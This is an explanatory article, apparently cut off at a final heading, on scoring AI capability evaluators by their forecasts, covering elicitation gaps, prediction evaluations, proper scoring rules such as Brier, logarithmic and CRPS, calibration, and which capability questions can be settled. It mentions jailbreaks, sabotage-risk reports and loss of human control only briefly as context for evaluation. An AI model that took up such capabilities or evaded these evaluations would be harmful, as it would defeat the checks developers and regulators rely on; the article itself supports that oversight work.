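# Scoring AI evaluators on forecasts of future capabilities

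## Why score AI evaluators on forecasts?

AI evaluators are people and organisations that test AI models and report on their capabilities and risks. Some work inside the companies that build the models. Others work for government institutes or for small outside groups, mostly nonprofits, such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), Apollo Research and Transluce. Developers use the findings when they decide whether to release a model and how closely to guard it. The most serious findings concern events that have never happened, such as the loss of human control over a powerful AI system, so experience is little help in telling a good evaluator from a bad one. Some researchers have therefore suggested asking evaluators to predict things that will soon become known, and scoring the predictions.

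### What evaluators measure

Evaluators typically give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Some tests check for bad behaviour, such as lying, and others examine a company's safety procedures. Capability evaluations test what a model can do. Those relevant here mostly cover fields such as hacking and biology, where a model's abilities could be dangerous if misused.

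An evaluation's result depends a good deal on elicitation, the evaluator's work of getting a model's best performance through better prompts, tools, agent software or further training. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites an example from CyberSecEval 2, a computer security benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the benchmark's buffer overflow vulnerabilities, which are programming errors that let an attacker write past the end of a block of memory. A project called Naptime then put new software around the same model, which exploited 71% of the vulnerabilities at the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's test result and the result that better elicitation would have produced. In this case it was at least 66 percentage points.

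These results affect decisions through capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, set in advance, at which a developer must strengthen its safeguards. Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each tied safeguards and release decisions to such levels. OpenAI, for instance, rated its o1-preview model "medium" for persuasion and for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's rules at the time allowed the release of models that scored medium or below once safeguards were in place, so it could release o1-preview.

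Success in a capability evaluation is solid evidence that a model can do a task, but failure is much weaker evidence that it can't. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound, because there is no principled way to tell whether the evaluator got the best out of the model. Apollo Research, itself an evaluator, conceded that the field had no way to quantify "how hard we tried".

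Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this mathematically in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They place danger on a single scale and take the evaluator's estimate to be the highest level at which any test succeeded. Each stretch of the scale has a test sensitivity r, the rate at which the tests detect danger there. If r is the same everywhere, the chance that testing reveals the crossing of a threshold is 1 − e^(−rd), where d is how far past the threshold the model already is. If d is 1, for example, the evaluator detects the crossing 63% of the time when r = 1, but only 18% of the time when r = 0.2. The estimate is also too low, on a long enough scale by an average of 1/r, which is one unit when r = 1 and five when r = 0.2. Both evaluators will often report the same thing, that the model showed no sign of crossing the threshold. A reader needs to know r to judge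 how much evidence that report provides, and Bova and colleagues expect that the distribution r determines will usually be hard to establish.

### Verdicts without outcomes

A weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain for tomorrow knows by tomorrow night whether it rained, and after a year of daily forecasts has about 365 outcomes for checking their accuracy. An evaluator who judges whether an AI model could help cause a catastrophe has no comparable set of outcomes for checking those judgments.

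If an evaluator calls a model safe and the year after its release passes without a catastrophe, that is only weak evidence that the evaluator was right. One would expect the same outcome if the model was dangerous but nobody with bad intentions got far enough with it. Suppose one evaluator puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% a year and another puts it at 10%. A year without catastrophe has a probability of 99% under the first estimate and 90% under the second, so it favours the first by a factor of only 1.1. Ten such years in a row would favour it by a factor of about 2.6 if the yearly risk stayed the same, but no model stays at the frontier that long.

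A verdict of "dangerous" has a different problem, because acting on it can prevent anyone from testing it. If the developer holds the model back or adds safeguards and no disaster follows, the evaluator may have prevented a disaster or raised a false alarm, and the observed outcome is the same either way. The more consistently developers act on warnings, the less anyone can learn from events whether the warnings were right.

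Others can still examine the evaluator's reasoning. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI research and development, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied in part on a survey about use of the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size and to the granularity and framing of its questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. The criticism is useful, but the two groups of experts still disagree, and no event will show which was right.

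Outsiders often cannot follow an evaluator's reasoning. METR could freely publish the highest-level conclusions about risk from its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained quite unsure how to read it. Routine measurements also require judgement. In June, METR (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes with a given success rate. The estimate depended heavily on how METR detected and treated certain runs, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the evaluation.

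This reliance on trust matters more since the autumn of 2026. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly endorsed the idea. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes the same groups as having been in a "relatively sleepy corner" of the industry only two months earlier. The large US developers then signed a White House accord with a voluntary pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that by 15 October six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems at Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything that bears on safety, so it shows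 the material to evaluators and has them share evidence and "reasoned conclusions". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced a programme with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Safety researchers quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) consider it much narrower than what Altman had promised. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Better access gives evaluators more evidence, but it does not show the public whether they judge that evidence well.

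### The proposal and its two parts

If neither events nor published evidence can show whether an evaluator is reliable, a record on other questions might. Under the proposal, an evaluator gives probabilities for resolvable questions, which rules fixed in advance will settle by a stated date. Someone scores those probabilities once the answers are known, and the scored forecasts form the evaluator's track record. The next step is to ask what that record implies for the target question. This is the question people care about, such as the probability of catastrophe, and it may never be settled in time to be useful.

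A resolvable question about the elicitation gap could be whether another team, with three more months and better agent software, will get this model past 50% on this test. A question could also be about the successor model, either the next one from the same developer or the next at the frontier. In the terms of Bova and colleagues' model, a forecast of what further elicitation will find is an imperfect forecast of how far the current estimate falls short of true capability, because further elicitation also yields only a lower bound.

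Evaluators and developers already make such predictions without writing them down. Apollo Research gives the example of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer harmful requests it should refuse. Developers test for them extensively before a release and presumably conclude that the model is hard to jailbreak. Yet users had jailbroken almost every recent model within hours or days of release. If developers had attached a probability to each of those conclusions, they would have had a long and rather poor track record by 2024.

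Scoring such forecasts is less contentious than using the scores to judge how well an evaluator can answer the target question, and this second step needs defending. An evaluator could be excellent at predicting next quarter's test results and have no special insight into whether a model could cause a disaster.

### Chan's prediction evaluations

Alan Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), worked out a procedure for a closely related idea, which he calls a prediction evaluation, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*. He credits an earlier blog post, *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, with briefly discussing it. His concern is that people will use a released model in far more situations than any laboratory can try, so a decision to release it depends on someone's understanding of how test results generalise to new conditions. Chan reasons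 that a developer who cannot predict the results of some additional tests probably cannot predict the model's behaviour in the world either.

His worked example assumes a licensing regime, in which a developer needs a regulator's approval before releasing a high-risk model. The developer has submitted the model with an initial set of test results.

1. The regulator builds a second set of tests, with the same category of task but possibly a wider variety of inputs.
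2. It puts the developer in a monitored environment where the developer cannot run these tests on the model.
3. It gives the developer a detailed description of the tests.
4. For each test, it asks whether the model will succeed, yes or no.
5. The developer hands in its predictions.
6. The regulator, acting as judge, compares them with what the model does.

If the developer does little better than chance, the regulator has reason to be cautious. It could ask for more extensive testing, attach conditions to the release, such as stricter monitoring, or block release and further training until the developer does better in a later round. Chan leaves open which of these would be appropriate and when.

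The exercise tests understanding because the developer cannot run the tests in the second step. If it could, it would simply report the results. Chan also suggests limiting, for example, the time or computing power available for the prediction, or how much the developer learns about the tests. The limits must not be so strict that nobody could predict the results of even a well-understood model. The second set of tests must also differ meaningfully from the first. If the first set concerns help with certain chemical weapons, the second might cover others.

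Chan takes chance performance on yes/no questions to be about 50%, which is right for someone who flips a coin. But if the model fails nine tests in ten, a developer who always predicts failure scores 90% without showing any understanding of the model. A better baseline is the control group in his appendix, which knows only basic facts such as the model's size and the computing power used to train it. A developer with full knowledge of the model should beat that group.

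Yes/no forecasts also leave out how likely the forecaster thinks each outcome is, which matters particularly for dangerous capabilities. If one developer thinks a model has a 30% chance of completing each of ten hazardous tasks and another puts the chance at 1%, both will answer "no" ten times and receive the same mark. A regulator would want to treat the two beliefs very differently. This is one reason the proposal to score evaluators asks for probabilities.

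Chan also notes that underestimating a model's dangerous abilities is usually worse than overestimating them, so a regulator may want to penalise underestimates more heavily. Developers would then have a reason to exaggerate. He suggests that the judge could grade the reasoning as well as the prediction, or penalise consistent overestimation across many rounds.

He says he is unsure whether scoring evaluators on forecasts is worth doing. A developer who wants more confidence could run a wider range of tests instead of making predictions. If all of them come out well, the developer may be justified in thinking the model safe, even if some results were a surprise. This objection seems right for any situation that a test can reproduce, since a result is better than a forecast of it. The objection is weaker for situations that no one can test safely or affordably, and for models that do not exist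 yet, because somebody then has to extrapolate from what is known.

Chan also doubts that accuracy varies enough between the people who predict, or between the models they predict about; everyone may be bad at it. He grants that this would be useful to learn once, but sees little point in repeating the exercise case by case. The same would be true of a scheme for ranking evaluators. A regulator who learned that all evaluators err widely might leave a large safety margin, but would still not know which evaluator to believe.

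### Guarantees, probabilities and the time available

Prediction evaluations concern one model at one moment. Developers' safety plans also need to anticipate future models, usually by looking for precursor capabilities, milder abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart think this method rests on assumptions that nobody can justify. A dangerous capability may follow its precursor before the next round of testing, or the two may appear together because a third factor produced both. They argue that evaluations currently cannot reliably forecast the specific capabilities of future systems.

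A track record would be evidence on that claim. In *Declare and Justify* (2024), the earlier paper they build on, Barnett and Thiergart remark that a record of successful predictions could give people confidence in evaluators' forecasts, but that no such record existed and few generations of models may remain in which to build one. It seems that still no organization scores AI evaluators' forecasts. Their point about time is serious, because a developer releases only so many new models before the one that matters, and there are few forecasts to make about a single model's successor. Questions about elicitation ease the shortage of forecasts somewhat, since an evaluator can ask several about every model.

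A comment in the online discussion of *The Evals Gap* distinguishes two kinds of prediction that the record could contain, strict guarantees and probabilistic predictions. A strict guarantee would be close to a mathematical proof that a model will not behave in a certain way, whatever elicitation techniques people invent later. The commenter does not expect evaluators to achieve that. A probabilistic prediction gives a range of likely capabilities and a rule for acting on it. For instance, an evaluator might estimate what the model could do if a determined actor spent $1 million on enhancing it four years from now. If the upper end of the 95% range crosses the agreed level, the developer treats the model as though it had crossed that level. The commenter proposes that evaluators record how much money, labour and computing power they put into elicitation, predict what ten, a hundred or a thousand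 times as much would achieve, and correct for how wrong their past predictions were.

Another participant in the discussion doubted that tests of outward behaviour could ever support more than an informal expert impression that the risk is acceptably low, even with good data on how elicitation improves. The doubt is reasonable, but it is also a reason to keep score, because an informal impression stated as a probability can be checked against later results. Although one counterexample refutes a guarantee, neither outcome refutes a forecast of 5%, so judging it requires many forecasts and a rule for scoring them.

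## How does a proper scoring rule reward an honest probability?

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. Forecasters who know the rule can work out which probabilities should score best, and these may differ from what they believe. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) described how weather forecasters could end up "playing the system", because it is often easier to analyse how a forecast will affect the score than to analyse the weather. He proposed a score that forecasters could not expect to improve by stating anything other than their real estimate.

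A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster's expected score is best when they state the probability they believe. It is strictly proper if every other answer has a worse expected score. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits John McCarthy with the first clear statement of the idea, in 1956. The formulas below treat scores as penalties, so lower is better, although some authors treat them as rewards and reverse the direction.

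### The Brier score

For a yes/no question, the Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (p − y)²

A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible forecast scores 1. (Brier himself added up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his figures run from 0 to 2.)

Suppose an evaluator believes that a successor model will pass a certain hacking test with probability q, but reports p. The score will be (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q. The expected score is therefore

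q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The report affects only the first term, which is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. The second term comes from the evaluator's own uncertainty. An evaluator who believes the probability is 30% expects a score of 0.21 by reporting 30%, and a worse score of 0.25 by reporting either 10% or 50%.

This holds on average, but not on every question. If the model fails the test, the evaluator who said 10% scores 0.01 and the one who said 30% scores 0.09. An honest forecast can also be inaccurate. If models pass such tests with frequency t, an evaluator who always reports p averages (p − t)² + t(1 − t), so the rule still penalizes a sincere but ill-informed evaluator for the gap between p and t. This gives evaluators a reason to find out more, in addition to removing the reason to shade a forecast.

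A simpler score, the absolute difference between p and y, lacks this property. Its expected value is q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, or q + p(1 − 2q), which is a straight line in p, so the best answer is always at one end. An evaluator who believes the probability is 30% expects a score of 0.42 for reporting 30% and 0.30 for reporting 0%, where lower is better. Anyone whose belief is below 50% should report 0%, so asking for probabilities yields no more information than asking for yes or no.

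Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, use real data to show how badly an improper rule can mislead people. They took 16,015 records of 48-hour forecasts of sea-level pressure in the Pacific Northwest, each based on five runs of a weather model. The five runs agreed too closely, and the typical error was about 1.55 times the typical spread. They multiplied the spread by various factors and scored the results. Four proper scores were best at factors between 1.62 and 2.41, which widened the forecasts to better match the size of the errors. The linear score, which is the probability density the forecast gave to the observed value, was best at a factor of 0.05, which would have made the already overconfident forecasts twenty times narrower.

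### Confident misses

The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, which Gneiting and Raftery trace back to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened:

Logarithmic score = −ln(p) if the event happens, −ln(1 − p) if it does not

The expected score is −q ln(p) − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope with respect to p is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p). This is zero only when p equals q, so this rule is strictly proper too. The evaluator who believes the probability is 30% expects a score of 0.61 from reporting 30% and 0.76 from reporting 10%.

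The two rules differ most when an event happens that the forecaster had all but ruled out:

| Probability given to an event that happened | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.3 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.9 |
| 0% | 1 | infinite |

Under the Brier score, the penalty for a confident miss is never more than 1. The logarithmic score has no such limit, so a single 0% forecast that proves wrong would make an evaluator's average penalty infinite, however good the other forecasts were. According to a blog post at Decision Science News, the decision theorist Robert Winkler treated any probability below 0.001 as 0.001 in experiments in 1971, which caps the penalty at 6.9. With this cap, the score no longer distinguishes one chance in a thousand from one in a million.

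A strictly proper rule ranks a perfect forecaster first in the long run, but two such rules can rank everyone else differently. Suppose a dangerous capability turns up in 10% of comparable models, and one evaluator always says 1% while another always says 25%. The first has the better average Brier score, 0.098 against 0.113, and the second has the better logarithmic score, 0.40 against 0.47 (lower is better for both). Waghmare and Ziegel point out that such differences can remain even with an infinite number of outcomes, and that whoever runs the comparison must choose a rule to suit its purpose. The public forecasting platform Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, and Metaculus uses the logarithmic one. An advantage of the logarithmic score for dangerous capabilities is that it penalises near-certain denial most heavily, although one or two misses can then dominate a whole record. The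 organisers should announce the rule before anyone forecasts.

### Quantities and dates

Much of what evaluators could forecast is a quantity, such as the successor model's time horizon in hours. One could ask whether it will exceed 16 hours, but the answer would not distinguish a forecaster who expected 17 from one who expected 100. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) assesses the whole distribution:

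CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

Here F(z) is the probability the forecaster gives to a result of z or less, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the actual result y is z or less and 0 otherwise. Each value of z corresponds to a yes/no question, "will the time horizon be at most z hours?", and the formula adds up the Brier scores for all of them. An honest answer is best for each question, so the sum is also proper.

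Suppose an evaluator gives a 50% chance to a time horizon of 10 hours and a 50% chance to 20 hours, and the result is 12. Between 10 and 12 hours, the evaluator's F is 0.5 and the right answer is 0, which contributes 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. Between 12 and 20 hours, F is 0.5 and the right answer is 1, which contributes 0.25 × 8 = 2. The CRPS is therefore 2.5 hours. For a forecast of a single number, the CRPS is the absolute error, so a forecast of 15 hours would have scored 3, slightly worse than the forecast that reported both possibilities.

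Time horizons tend to grow by multiples, so an error of 10 hours matters more when the result is 12 hours than when it is 200. The organisers can account for this by scoring the logarithm of the time horizon, so that errors are measured in doublings, provided they decide to do so in advance.

Dates work the same way, with days in place of hours. An evaluator might give a distribution for the day a model first passes a given test. If none has passed by the end of the scoring period, the judge can still add up the Brier scores for each day until then. The shortened sum remains proper because it includes only questions whose answers are known by then.

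Evaluators may prefer to state a bound, for example that there is a 90% chance of the time horizon being below 40 hours. Quantile loss is the proper rule for this. If r is the stated bound and a is its level, here 0.9, then

Quantile loss = a(y − r) if y is above r, and (1 − a)(r − y) if y is below r

If the evaluator's 90% upper bound is 40 hours, a result of 50 hours gives a penalty of 0.9 × 10 = 9, while a result of 30 hours gives a penalty of 0.1 × 10 = 1. Each hour above the bound therefore adds nine times as much to the penalty as each hour below it. The evaluator still minimizes the expected penalty by reporting an honest bound. Raising the bound by an hour adds 0.1 to the penalty if the result lies below it and subtracts 0.9 if the result lies above it. The expected increase and decrease balance exactly where the evaluator thinks there is a 90% chance of the result lying below the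 bound.

A lower and an upper bound make an interval, and it is tempting to check simply how often the intervals contain the result. Gneiting and Raftery simulated three ways of producing 95% intervals, and all three contained the result about 95% of the time. The method with the narrowest intervals on average, 3.79 units against 4.00 for the standard method, looked best on those two measures. But it became narrowest just when the uncertainty was greatest. The interval score, which adds the width of the interval to a penalty for the distance of any miss, ranked the standard method first, at 9.55 against 10.64. (Those figures are penalties, so lower is better.)

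### Calibration and discrimination

A mediocre Brier score can have different causes, which call for different remedies. The evaluator may be poorly calibrated, meaning, for example, that events it gives a 30% probability do not happen about 30% of the time. Or it may be poor at discrimination, meaning that it doesn't reliably give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't.

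The meteorologist Allan Murphy separated the two in 1973. One sorts the forecasts into groups by stated probability. In a group with stated probability P, let n be the number of forecasts and f the share of those events that happened. Let N be the number of forecasts in all groups together and F₀ the share of all events that happened. Then

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

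- miscalibration is the sum over groups of (n/N)(P − f)²
- discrimination is the sum over groups of (n/N)(f − F₀)²
- uncertainty is F₀(1 − F₀), which depends on the questions alone

Murphy called the first two reliability and resolution. In an invented example, three evaluators answer the same 100 questions, and 30 of the events happen, 5 among the first 50 questions and 25 among the last 50.

| Evaluator | First 50 questions | Last 50 questions | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
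|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| B | 10% | 50% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| C | 1% | 80% | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

Evaluator A is perfectly calibrated but knows nothing about which models are dangerous. C sorts the questions as well as B but is far too confident, and so scores worse than A even though C's forecasts contain more information. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, shows that the miscalibration term equals the improvement in score from replacing each stated probability with how often the event happened when that probability was given. A regulator with a long record of C's work could read "1%" as 10% and "80%" as 50%, and would then have B's forecasts. Without that record, the regulator would take C's 1% at face value and underestimate the danger tenfold.

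Real forecasts often look more like C's than like A's. Brier tabulated 85 rain forecasts. It rained on 7% of the occasions given less than a 20% chance, but on only half of those given 80% or more. The forecasters could tell wet periods from dry ones but overstated the chance of rain. Brier added that the usefulness of forecasts depends both on how well they match observed frequencies and on how often they are close to 0% or 100%.

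*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the same division to every proper score and proves that a better-informed forecaster gains on the discrimination term. That term is therefore the one to check to see whether an evaluator has learned anything from access to a developer's internal systems. Estimating it requires many forecasts at each stated probability.

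### Skill relative to a baseline

Is 0.17 a good Brier score? Derr and Williamson (2024), in *Forecast Evaluation and the Relationship of Regret and Calibration*, observe that a score of this kind carries an implicit baseline, a predictor who knows the truth. Nobody can match that. It is more informative to compare evaluators with a forecast that anyone could have produced cheaply, and meteorologists do so with a skill score:

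Skill = 1 − (forecaster's average score ÷ baseline's average score)

Perfect forecasts have a skill of 1, forecasts as good as the baseline have a skill of 0, and worse forecasts have negative skill. If the baseline is a constant forecast of 30%, evaluator B has a skill of 1 − 0.17/0.21, or about 0.19.

The result depends heavily on the baseline. Weather forecasters traditionally use the long-run average, but Siegert warns that this is often a poor choice when the data show a trend. In his example, forecasts of European summer temperatures from 1983 to 2009 had an average CRPS of 0.138 degrees. Forecasting the average of all the summers scored 0.22, so the forecasts had a skill of about 0.37. A statistical forecast from the previous summer's temperature, which picks up some of the warming, scored 0.18, and using it as the baseline lowered the skill to about 0.23.

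The trend in AI is much steeper than the trend in European summers. If time horizons have been doubling every six months and the best model now stands at 10 hours, extending the trend gives a forecast of 20 hours for six months from now. An evaluator who also says 20 hours may be right, but has shown no insight beyond that extrapolation. Beating a baseline of "no change" would show no insight either. The natural baseline for successor models is therefore an extrapolation of the trend, with a spread based on how far past results have strayed from it. For elicitation questions, the baseline could be the average gain that later teams achieved on earlier models.

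Comparing raw scores across different sets of questions is a mistake, even when everyone uses the same rule. Suppose one evaluator answers questions about events that happen 5% of the time and says 5% to all of them. The average Brier score will be 0.0475. Another evaluator answers questions where half the events happen and scores 0.15, compared with 0.25 for saying 50% every time. The second evaluator has the worse score but is the only one who did better than giving the base rate. Gneiting and Raftery say that scores are directly comparable only if they refer to exactly the same situations, because otherwise one cannot easily separate the forecaster's performance from the difficulty of the questions. Skill scores, which measure improvement over a baseline, only partly solve this problem, since a baseline can be easier to beat on some questions than on others.

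Skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, because the baseline's score in the denominator varies with the outcomes. This gives forecasters a small reason to hedge. Murphy showed that, for the Brier score, the benefit of hedging becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. With few forecasts, it is safer to subtract the baseline's score than to divide by it. If the organisers fix the baseline forecast beforehand, the evaluator can't affect its score, so the difference between the two scores remains proper.

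### Punishing underestimates of danger

The Brier score penalizes a missed danger and a false alarm equally. A forecast of 10% for a capability that appears receives a penalty of 0.81, as does a forecast of 90% for one that doesn't. A regulator may well think the missed danger is much worse. To reflect that, the regulator could multiply the penalty by some number w, say 5, whenever the capability appears.

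The expected score then becomes wq(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Setting its slope to zero gives the report that minimises it:

p = wq / (wq + 1 − q)

With w = 5, an evaluator who believes 10% should report 0.5/1.4, or about 36%. One who believes 30% should report 68%. The regulator could recover the belief by applying the formula backwards, but only if every evaluator has calculated the best answer exactly. A reader who sees "36%" in a published report can't know whether the evaluator believes 36% or 10%.

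In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) studied the extreme form of this weighting, in which people judge forecasters only after a disaster. They write that "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy" in that case. In a simulation, they compared the best possible forecast with a deliberately misguided one that added 2.5 to it. Over all 10,000 cases, the best forecast had a mean squared error of 0.67 and the misguided one 6.96. Over only the largest 5% of outcomes, the misguided forecast had the lower error, 1.61 compared with 2.12.

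A scoring rule can penalise missed dangers more heavily and still be proper. A theorem that Leonard Savage published in 1971, and that Gneiting and Raftery state rigorously, shows how to construct such rules. The construction starts with a curve of the expected score that an honest forecaster should receive at each belief from 0 to 1. The curve must bend downwards throughout, like an arch. A forecaster who reports p is scored using the tangent to the arch at p. The score is the tangent's height at 1 if the event happens and its height at 0 if it does not. A forecaster who believes q and reports p therefore expects a score equal to the tangent's height at q. Since the tangent touches the arch at p and lies above it everywhere else, the forecaster gets the lowest expected score by reporting q.

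The Brier score comes from the arch q(1 − q), which has its peak at 50%. A lopsided arch gives a lopsided rule that is just as proper. Winkler's 1994 paper *Evaluating Probabilities* introduced a family of asymmetric rules, and applied a quadratic one to a large set of rain forecasts. Its aim was to measure skill better and make scores more comparable between situations, so the peak of the arch belongs at a baseline probability c instead of 50%. A quadratic rule of this type can take the following form, in which a perfect forecast scores 0 and repeating the baseline scores 1 whatever happens:

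| Report | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| p below c | 1 + [(1 − p)² − (1 − c)²] / c² | p² / c² |
| p at or above c | (1 − p)² / (1 − c)² | 1 + (p² − c²) / (1 − c)² |

Let c be 10%. A forecast of 0% for a capability that appears receives a penalty of 20, and a forecast of 100% for one that does not appear receives a penalty of about 2.2. An evaluator who believes the probability is 10% expects a penalty of 1.00 for reporting 10%, 1.08 for reporting 36%, and 1.64 for reporting 2%. The honest forecast still has the lowest expected penalty, and understating the probability here raises the penalty more than overstating it.

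For quantities, a threshold-weighted score multiplies each Brier score inside the CRPS by a weight that depends on z, for instance 5 above 16 hours and 1 below. The score remains proper because the weight doesn't depend on the result. In the earlier example, with equal chances of 10 and 20 hours and a result of 12, the penalty rises from 2.5 to 6.5, because the forecaster gave too much probability to a range that the regulator cares about. Specialists disagree about how useful this weighting is. Simulations by Lerch and colleagues cast doubt on whether weighted rules identify the better forecaster more reliably than ordinary ones do. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) defends them for cases where only part of the range is of interest, since a forecaster may be good there and poor elsewhere. A single threshold can also miss the danger, because severe effects often result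 from several moderate events in combination. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) makes this point and develops weighted rules for several quantities at once. A model with middling ability at each step of an attack could likewise cause severe harm.

A regulator can also leave the scoring rule unchanged and account for the asymmetry when deciding whether to act. If ignoring a real danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, acting is the better choice whenever the probability exceeds 10%, because at 10% the expected harms of the two errors are equal (0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1). If the evaluator honestly reports 12%, the regulator demands safeguards. This arrangement seems cleaner because evaluators have no special authority to decide how much worse one error is than the other, and different readers of the same forecast may weigh the errors differently.

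Chan proposes two remedies for exaggeration. One is to grade the reasoning, which lets a regulator assess forecasts before any outcomes arrive and can expose a high probability that has no support. But this depends on the judge's opinion of an argument, and scoring was supposed to provide a check on expert opinion. The other is to penalise consistent overestimation, which amounts to a calibration test in one direction. An evaluator who reports 36% for events that happen 10% of the time will fail it after enough forecasts. If the fivefold penalty for misses also stays in place, the evaluator has an incentive to exaggerate from that penalty and an incentive to hold back from the new one, and nothing ensures that the two balance at the honest probability.

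## Which questions about future capabilities can be settled?

All of these scoring rules need an outcome that the forecaster and the judge both accept. That is harder to get for AI models than for rain, because tests change, developers cancel models, and two people can understand "passes the hacking test" differently. Still, at least four kinds of question can usually be settled within a year or so.

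| Question | Who produces the answer | Usual wait | What a good forecast requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will the same model score after more elicitation? | The developer, or an outside team with access to the model | Weeks to months | Knowing how much the first round of testing missed |
| What will the successor model score on the same tests? | The developer, or an evaluator with early access | Until the next model, often a few months | Knowing how fast capabilities are growing, and what the developer is working on |
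| What will the model score on tests the forecaster has not seen? | Whoever holds the tests | Days, once the tests exist | Understanding how results on some tasks carry over to others |
| How much will the model help people in a controlled trial? | Researchers who recruit participants | Many months | Knowing how test scores translate into what people can do |

### More elicitation, new models, unseen tests and trials

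Better elicitation can move a model across a capability threshold. In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card (a report on a model's tests) for Claude Mythos Preview. In one test, a model has to make a piece of code run faster. Anthropic equated a 200-fold speedup with eight hours of human work and a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, achieved a 190-fold speedup with the standard agent software, just short of the eight-hour mark, and a 427-fold speedup with experimental software, well past the 40-hour mark.

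An evaluator who had seen only the first result and thought the second very unlikely would have misjudged how thorough the first test was. Questions of this kind measure such errors. They also make vague caveats checkable. In a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic (2025) admitted that it lacked high confidence in its elicitation of the relevant capabilities. If it had also given a probability that three more months of work would push the scores past a stated level, readers would have known how low that confidence was. However, evaluators often do the further elicitation themselves, so they can influence the answer.

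New models usually do better than their predecessors, but not always. Tested with the standard software, Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5 on three of the six AI research tests for which Anthropic gives results. Mythos Preview then beat both models on all six. Someone who always predicted improvement from one model to the next would have been right nine times out of twelve, so a useful forecaster has to know which tests a new model won't improve on.

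How long a question takes to settle depends on the developer, which may not run a full set of tests on every new model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company's rules for managing catastrophic risk, required comprehensive tests after either a fourfold increase in "effective compute" or six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Effective compute combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. Claude Opus 4.1 met neither condition, so Anthropic ran only voluntary automated tests on it.

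Tests that the forecaster has not seen come closest to Chan's prediction evaluations. A biology test of Mythos Preview shows how they could work. Anthropic used an unpublished problem in designing RNA sequences and gave the model a graphics processor, two hours of tool use and one million tokens (units of text). The biotechnology company Dyno graded eight attempts by the rubric it had applied to human candidates. Anthropic had defined two thresholds, beating the 75th percentile of the human participants and beating the best of them. On average, the model passed the first threshold but not the second, both in predicting how sequences would function and in designing new ones. Because the test had a budget, two thresholds and an outside grader, an evaluator could have stated a probability for each threshold beforehand. The weakness of such tests is that somebody has to keep writing new problems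 as people publish or use up the old ones.

Of the four, controlled trials are the closest to what people fear, because they measure what humans can do with a model's help. Typically, some participants get the model and others only a search engine. Anthropic reported in 2024 that such trials took a lot of time and needed good expert baselines and enough participants. A trial's size also affects how the question should be phrased. Suppose 20% of people can complete a laboratory task without the model and 30% can with it, and the trial has 100 people in each group. The true difference is 10 percentage points, but the standard error of the measured difference is about 6, so the trial has less than a 40% chance of finding a statistically significant effect. Even an evaluator who is certain that the model helps this much should give that result a probability below 40%. It is better to state the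 trial's size and ask for a distribution over the measured difference.

### Anthropic's forecast for Claude 3 Opus

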